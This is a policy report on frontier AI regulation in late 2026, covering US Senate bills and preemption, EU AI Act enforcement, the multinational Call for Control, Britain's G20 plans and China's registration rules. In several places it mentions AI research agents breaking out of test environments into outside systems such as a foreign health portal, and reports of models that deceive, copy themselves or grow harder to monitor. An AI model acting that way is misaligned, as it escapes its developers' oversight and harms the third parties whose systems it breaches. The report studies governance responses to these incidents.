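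On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal act would set a minimum and states could go beyond it. If the act gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling. A floor reassures states but gives companies much less of the uniformity they want. Someone must also decide which laws are "more protective", which can be hard if, for example, a state requires faster reports but about fewer kinds of incident.

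### The bill that Cruz stopped

Senate Democrats tried to pass a bill quickly on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, when Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate for unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to put safety plans in place, give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. These details come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

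Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He spoke of an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

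The procedural objection has some merit, because the bill did not yet have a number and Congress should hold a hearing and a debate before creating a new regulator. Warner answered that the text was "as pared down as possible" and that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. His cosponsor Brian Schatz, of Hawaii, asked whether companies heading for the biggest IPOs in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

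Cruz's objection to the Commerce Department's role is less convincing. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported two weeks earlier that Senate negotiators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a "duty of care". These were apparently Cruz's own talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. If so, he was willing to give the department some power, and the dispute was about how much. A duty of care lets each company choose and defend its own precautions, whereas Warner's board would write the standards itself.

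Even if the board never blocked a model, the 45-day rule would require a developer to have the finished model, or something close to it, about six weeks before launch. That is a real burden, but it would also give government experts time to find a danger before customers did.

Cruz's talks had not produced a bill either. On the morning of Warner's request, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January.

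Some Republicans want stronger rules than Cruz does. Josh Hawley of Missouri called that same day for mandatory testing before deployment, citing national security. Two weeks earlier, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Mandatory testing therefore has support in both parties, but its supporters in the Senate did not control the committee or the schedule.

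### The Sanders bill and other Democratic proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed the most restrictive federal bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would not cover AI in general, which the White House calls "Super Intelligence".

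A ban responds to the worry that a sufficiently capable system could escape its developer's control. Rules on release cannot address this, because the danger would begin when the company builds the system, and a test before launch would come too late. Such a test would also have come too late for the far weaker models in the breaches of 2026.

It is hard to tell when a company is about to break the law. Developers often learn what a model can do only by training it, so a regulator would need earlier warning signs, such as the amount of computing power or the share of research that AI carries out unaided. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement has an advantage here because it targets an activity that inspectors could observe as it happens. An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue unless other governments adopted one.

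In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks. The same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. This kind of liability doesn't require a regulator to judge a model in advance, but the person harmed has to prove what caused the harm.

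### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then lose the committee chairs, including Cruz's, and the power to decide which AI bills get a hearing. Democratic chairs can summon executives and subpoena documents about incidents without the president's agreement. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the others.

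The new majority would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, to enact a duty to test models, a federal safety board, a ban on superintelligence or a preemption clause. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

Trump wants a national standard that overrides state laws, which his executive order could not create. He now needs Democratic votes to get one, and Democrats need his signature to enact binding safety rules, so the two sides have something to trade. Trahan's proposed federal minimum would give him little of what he wants, because California and New York could keep their stricter laws and add to them.

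## The European Union and South Korea: duties written into law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts binding duties on developers of frontier models and applies in the same form in all 27 member states. The US Congress is still debating such rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is solely responsible for enforcing the Act's rules on these models, through its AI Office. South Korea has a lighter law, in force since January 2026.

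### Why the EU chose a statute

The EU passed the Act under its power to build a single market. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, repeats the Act's original aims of a better-functioning internal market and wider use of trustworthy AI, with strong protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, a developer follows one set of model rules instead of 27. American companies want federal preemption for much the same reason.

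A statute should also tell companies in advance what the authorities expect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, promised developers a "clear, collaborative route to compliance", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. But companies still lack full certainty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission's guidelines on the model rules are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has not yet issued a fine or an order that a company could challenge in that court.

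The best argument for the statute is that its duties don't depend on a company's goodwill. Before August 2026 the Commission could only ask to examine a model. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office had its enforcement powers.

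### Which models the heavier duties cover

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely and affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition is much broader than California's test of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

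The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a type launched in 2022, would need about a month to do that much work. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice can arrive well before the model is finished.

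According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used, and the Commission may amend the criteria as technology changes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

The EU AI Act spares free and open-source models some of the paperwork, but Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

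### What a developer has to do

Article 55 of the Act sets out four duties for these models.

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.
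3. Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act doesn't list the tests or define what result makes a model too dangerous to release. A developer therefore has a legal duty to reduce risk but a good deal of freedom in deciding when it has done enough. The Commission can later disagree and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $3 million in New York.

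### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to turn these general duties into procedures. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and promises not to proceed if the company itself judges the risks unacceptable. By the day of release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision, although in some cases the full report can follow up to 15 working days later.

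The Code also defines "undue delay" by setting deadlines for a first report. A signatory has two days if its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI took 29 days to email Australia after recording the Medicare breach. If a similar break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, a signatory would have to report it to the AI Office within five days.

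Signing the Code is voluntary, but *Article 55* requires companies that don't sign to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and the prospect of closer scrutiny does put some pressure on them.

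The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI among the full signatories of the Code. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and OpenAI described signing as a commitment to bring capable and secure models to Europeans. Google hoped the Code would help Europeans get good AI tools but worried that the rules would slow AI development and deployment in Europe, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets.

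xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in its details, since the Act contains no five-day deadline or promise to hire outside evaluators. But Meta must still satisfy Article 55, and doing so without the Code's format arguably leaves it with more legal uncertainty than the companies that signed. No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories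 either.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The model duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes most of the powers in the table below.

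| Power | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Ask a developer for documents and answers | More than 30 companies, starting on 24 August |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts | None |
| Corrective measures | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
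| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market in an urgent case | None |
| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | None |

The first requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

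The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

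Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months is not long for a new regulator to reach this stage, especially with a small staff. In July the AI Office had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

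Enforcement also has political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Researchers and civil society groups had already urged the Commission to use its AI powers firmly. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

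The Commission still depends heavily on what developers tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. But Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to a report carried by Euronext. In either case, the information came from the developers. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims itself, including figures for computing power and test results.

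The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) provides the legal means for such checks. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal how officials are testing the model. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether that person had a contract with any AI developer in the previous twelve months, a rule that the White House Accord does not have for its auditors.

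### Whether the Commission can stop a release

Under the Act, a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model and does not have to wait after notifying the Commission. But the Commission has signed the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing before release.

After release, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Regnier raised this possibility on 11 September, when he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he described recall as a step for extreme cases. A withdrawal order would be much less effective against an open-weight model than against one that runs as a service, because downloaded copies would stay in use.

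The implementing act adds an emergency power that the Commission could probably use to block a launch. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. To make that finding before launch, it must already know enough about the unreleased model. Developers don't have to submit every model for testing, so the Commission may not find out in time.

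### The exemption for research

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic now have to explain. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exclusion applies to the companies' tests.

The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission a reasonable answer. Developers must address systemic risks that arise during a model's development as well as after its launch, according to the text in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest for a model already on sale when the test took place and weakest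 for one used only inside the company, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity.

If the lawyers are right, the EU's large fines and recall power do little about accidents in the laboratory. A developer could keep a dangerous model in-house for months, as long as it offered Europeans nothing based on it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, mostly concerned other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

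The duties for frontier models and their start date did not change. While the law was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over models.

The Omnibus widened the AI Office's responsibility for products built on models. The office now supervises most AI systems developed within the same corporate group as their underlying model. This lets one regulator examine a chatbot and its model together.

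### Delayed releases and smaller firms

Critics say the rules make Europeans wait for new models. Companies delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU in 2023 and 2024, before the Act's model duties applied. Google launched its Bard chatbot there months after its American and British release in 2023, a delay that followed questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In 2024 Apple delayed a set of AI features, blaming competition law, and Meta held back models that handle images, complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment while it was in dispute with privacy regulators. These cases show that European regulation can delay a launch, but they don't show that Article 55 has done so.

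Article 55 could still cause delays, especially if a company has to repeat tests or hire evaluators for Europe alone. The extra time should be modest for a developer that already tests its models and writes up the results, and the Code allows late reports, so paperwork need not hold up a launch. A company that fears an investigation might release its model in Europe last anyway. Such delays would be hard to measure because companies rarely have to explain them.

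The complaint about smaller firms has more support, but mainly for the rules the EU has postponed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the model duties. Regnier answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. According to the final Omnibus, compliance had proved more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

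For frontier models, the Commission replies that its approach lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". The compute threshold supports this claim because few small firms will cross it by accident. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the month of training described above would cost about $14 million before salaries and failed experiments. More small firms will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises it.

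Not all small firms want weaker enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, criticised the EU in July for its "silence" after the Hugging Face breach. Many such companies build products on other developers' models, so they have an interest in those models being safe.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties cover the most advanced AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Separate rules require companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and large foreign companies need a representative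 in the country.

The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to stop or correct it, but the act does not require approval before release. A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so the first fine cannot come before January 2027.

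## Governments seeking mandatory testing under an international agreement

In September 2026, Norway and Kenya joined Germany, Canada and others in asking for common rules, and perhaps an international body to check that developers follow them. Neither Norway nor Kenya is home to a frontier developer, and a company that disliked their rules could leave without losing much revenue. The European Union can set terms for frontier developers because few companies want to give up a market of some 450 million people.

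Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, initiated the governments' statement, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

### The case for an international agreement

Støre gave his main argument days before the launch, after Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, had warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Støre argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. An arms maker is subject to the laws of the country where it has its factories, but Norway has no similar power over a laboratory in San Francisco, so it needs help.

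The Medicare breach is the clearest example of a cross-border risk. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the Call about two days after his office learned of it. He had just urged the United States and China to cooperate on AI risks, according to Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026).

In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Finnish President Stubb thinks countries can compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that they should cooperate. Norwegian Prime Minister Støre wants development of the most advanced models to go no faster than people can keep control of it. He also praises what AI could do for science, business and public services.

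The signatories already carry part of the risk without receiving the profits or having any vote on how much risk is acceptable. If an American launch slipped by a month, their own hospitals and businesses would also wait for the new model. A sceptic could still object that restraint is easy to demand from other countries' companies, because the signatories would lose little from the delay while the developer would lose sales and perhaps its lead.

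### Who signed, and when

Finland published the Call on 21 September. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The other 21 are leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia
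- **Elsewhere in Europe:** Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Middle East:** Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Kazakhstan and Singapore
- **North America:** Canada

The Dutch government released the statement a day later. Stanciuc then counted 21 signatory countries and listed France among those that had not signed. Reports two days after that listed 22, including France. The signatories had left the text open for other leaders to endorse, which probably explains the increase.

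The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign. Eight of the original 20 countries belong to the EU, so the AI Act already applies in those eight.

### The three requests

The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. Testing would become legally mandatory only if a government passed a law, and the signatories don't promise to pass one. They also don't say what should happen when a model fails, so they are asking for a duty to test but not for a rule that blocks the release of models that fail.

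The signatories justify the Call partly by citing the break-ins of 2026. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent them. Independent evaluators could help more if they also examined how a company runs its own experiments, because they might notice that a supposedly sealed test environment is connected to the internet. Outside testers need the same scrutiny, since some of the incidents happened in tests that outsiders had built or run.

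The second request is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same failure to California, New York and the European Commission, each with its own deadline, without having to report it to the country where the damage occurred. A shared system could pass the report on to that country. It would need rules on who may read what, because a useful report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

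The same request covers access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation" for countries in every region. Moldova is unlikely to build its own testing institute, so without access to someone else's, its government would have to trust a developer's claim that a model is safe or rely on a larger country with its own interests.

The last request has attracted the most attention, though its wording is cautious. The signatories ask United Nations members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". If testers found that a model could design its successor with almost no human help, the institution would convene governments to decide on a response, but the Call gives it no power to stop the developer.

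A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold, but whether a model appears to cross it depends on how hard the testers try. The institution would therefore need good evaluators before its capability thresholds were of much use.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI two days after the Call's launch. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) and BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported most of the speeches.

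| Speaker | What the speaker asked for |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | An agreement against letting AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International cooperation, even between rivals, and decisions by accountable governments as well as by laboratories |
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI | Licensing of frontier AI |
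| Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | International regulation, as with nuclear technology |
| Ed Miliband, British foreign secretary | A single set of global standards, with the G20 as the place to discuss them |
| Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | No pause and no new structure of global governance |
| Fu Cong, Chinese ambassador | Freedom for each country to choose its technology, and support for open-source models |

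Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern AI, went further than the Call, whose signatories ask only for tests. He supported his case with the companies' own admissions that catastrophe is possible (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Miliband similarly thought the executives were telling governments in their testimony that companies could not be left to prevent disaster by themselves.

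The executives risked little by asking the Security Council for rules, because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions and Kratsios was there to reject global controls. Still, Amodei's requests were specific enough for a government to hold Anthropic to them. Having asked for common testing standards, Anthropic would find it awkward to oppose a bill that contains them.

Kratsios offered other countries a share in the technology's benefits. He had taken a similar position a year earlier, telling the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The break-ins of 2026 apparently did not change the administration's view of global institutions.

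China presents a different difficulty, because Beijing might describe a testing agreement among America's allies as the kind of technology clique Fu warned against when he criticized countries "banding together". China has its own proposals for AI governance through the UN, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China's speech as a call for shared global governance. Fu's support for open-source models makes testing before release more urgent, but the Call doesn't mention open-weight models.

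### Britain between the camps

Britain has promised binding rules for years but has not produced them. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto pledged to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, said ministers would seek suitable legislation, but they then repeatedly delayed the bill.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham did not mention mandatory testing under an international agreement in his main announcement on AI safety, published on 30 November (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would help protect the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack, but it would not require developers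 to test their models.

Britain's influence comes mainly from its AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models with the companies' cooperation. The latest budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Google DeepMind is also based in London, which gives Britain a connection to frontier development that the Call's original signatories lack.

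Burnham wants to use these advantages as a mediator. In September he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to broker a global AI agreement, and he presented the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). This may be why Britain did not sign the Call that week, since a mediator has some reason not to sign one side's petition.

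On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the matter had become more urgent. He read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

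Burnham hopes the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles:

1. People keep control of AI at every level, can tell when it is going wrong, and can intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

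Unlike the Call, these principles do not include mandatory testing before release, but Prime Minister Burnham may go further than the Call on independent checks. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he suggests that experts could work inside the laboratories. An inspector there could watch training and internal use, where the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches began.

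Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who published the transcript, asked whether companies would accept this. He complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told the government that intervention was needed. This support is politically useful, but a company can favour intervention in general and still object to an inspector publishing embarrassing findings.

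The compact's main advantage over the Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the group works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text. Burnham seems aware of the problem, and told the committee he had taken the word "guardrails" from Trump. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

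British and Norwegian ministers also agreed on 12 November to exchange testing methods and look for ways their countries' international initiatives could reinforce each other. The agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations.

### Canada and Japan

Canada supports November's Paris Call, the text of which Prime Minister Mark Carney's office published, but it also wants a part in building frontier models. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (March 2026), the two countries agreed to explore working together on models with safety as a "foundational design principle". A model of their own would make them less dependent on American suppliers but would not make those suppliers' models safer. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence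 and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 before Parliament had passed it.

Japan did not join the Call and prefers cooperation with companies to penalties. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and relies on government guidance, with no fines for developers. Japan also led the Group of Seven's work in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It is therefore closer to the United States than to Norway on whether rules should be legally binding, but it has shown much more interest than the Trump administration in writing international standards.

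### Whether an agreement can work without Washington and Beijing

The most serious objection to the Call is that nobody can verify compliance without American and Chinese consent. The models, their developers and most of the computers that train them are in those two countries. Barrot's nuclear comparison shows the difficulty, because international inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with the governments concerned and look for material they can weigh and seal. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show which model is training inside or what that model can do.

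Governments can carry out part of the Call without US permission, by sharing incident reports, pooling their evaluators or agreeing on how to test for a given danger. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). A small group like this could try out common procedures before anyone proposes them to 193 countries.

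Signatories with large markets can also make testing a condition of sale, as the EU already does for the most powerful models. If Canada, Australia and others adopted matching rules, developers would have a strong commercial reason to comply. These rules would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Signatories would also have to withstand American pressure, and Trump has already threatened Europe over its fines.

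American AI companies can agree to testing without the US president's agreement. Several already let British officials test their models, and California's agencies have proposed mandatory independent testing for companies in the state. But companies can end voluntary access whenever they want, and Congress could override a California law.

Supporters can also point out that treaties often begin without some important countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, but China and France, both nuclear powers, joined only in 1992. It is a weaker precedent than it seems, because the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated the treaty and supported it from the start. The Call's members include many of the countries at risk but neither of the two leading powers.

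None of these replies gives outsiders a way to check a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing abroad. If only American developers accepted inspection, Washington could fairly complain that the agreement slowed them but not their Chinese competitors. The cooperation Albanese urges between the United States and China is therefore nearly a precondition for the international body that he and the other signatories want.

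## China: registration before public release at home and United Nations rules abroad

Unlike the United States and the European Union, China requires companies to clear most generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. The authorities focus on the content of a model's output, especially about politics, and do not check models that companies keep for their own use. Internationally, China wants rules made through the United Nations and opposes any that would preserve the lead of a few countries.

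### How a service gets clearance

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other departments in July 2023. The measures require a security assessment and registration for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which describes nearly every public chatbot. An application goes through four steps:

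1. The company assesses its service against a national standard, either by itself or with an outside assessor.
2. It applies to the cyberspace office of its province and hands over the assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tries out the service and forwards the application to the CAC in Beijing.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company displays its registration number to users.

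An app built on a registered model needs only a simpler local registration. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services. Registration is officially a filing, not a licence, but a company that launches a service without it risks an order to suspend the service.

### Political content and dangerous capability

The national standards committee for cybersecurity, known as TC260, set out the tests in a February 2024 document. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors try at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer concern China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics. A national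 standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

Eight of the 31 risks come under "core socialist values". They include incitement to overthrow the state, damage to the national image, terrorism and pornography. The rest deal with discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, personal rights and accuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. None of the 31 concerns whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network by itself. TC260 advised providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks. A model with a dangerous skill could therefore pass without being tested for it.

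Still, the CAC could probably add tests for such skills to its existing procedure, while the US Congress would first have to create a procedure. Agreeing on what safety means may be harder. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to Chinese AI policy, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

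### Internal use and open weights

The Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company can therefore use an unregistered model to write code or build its next model, or sell an unregistered service solely to customers outside China. If a Chinese research agent broke into a foreign health portal during training, as OpenAI's did, the registration rules would not have applied to the agent before the break-in.

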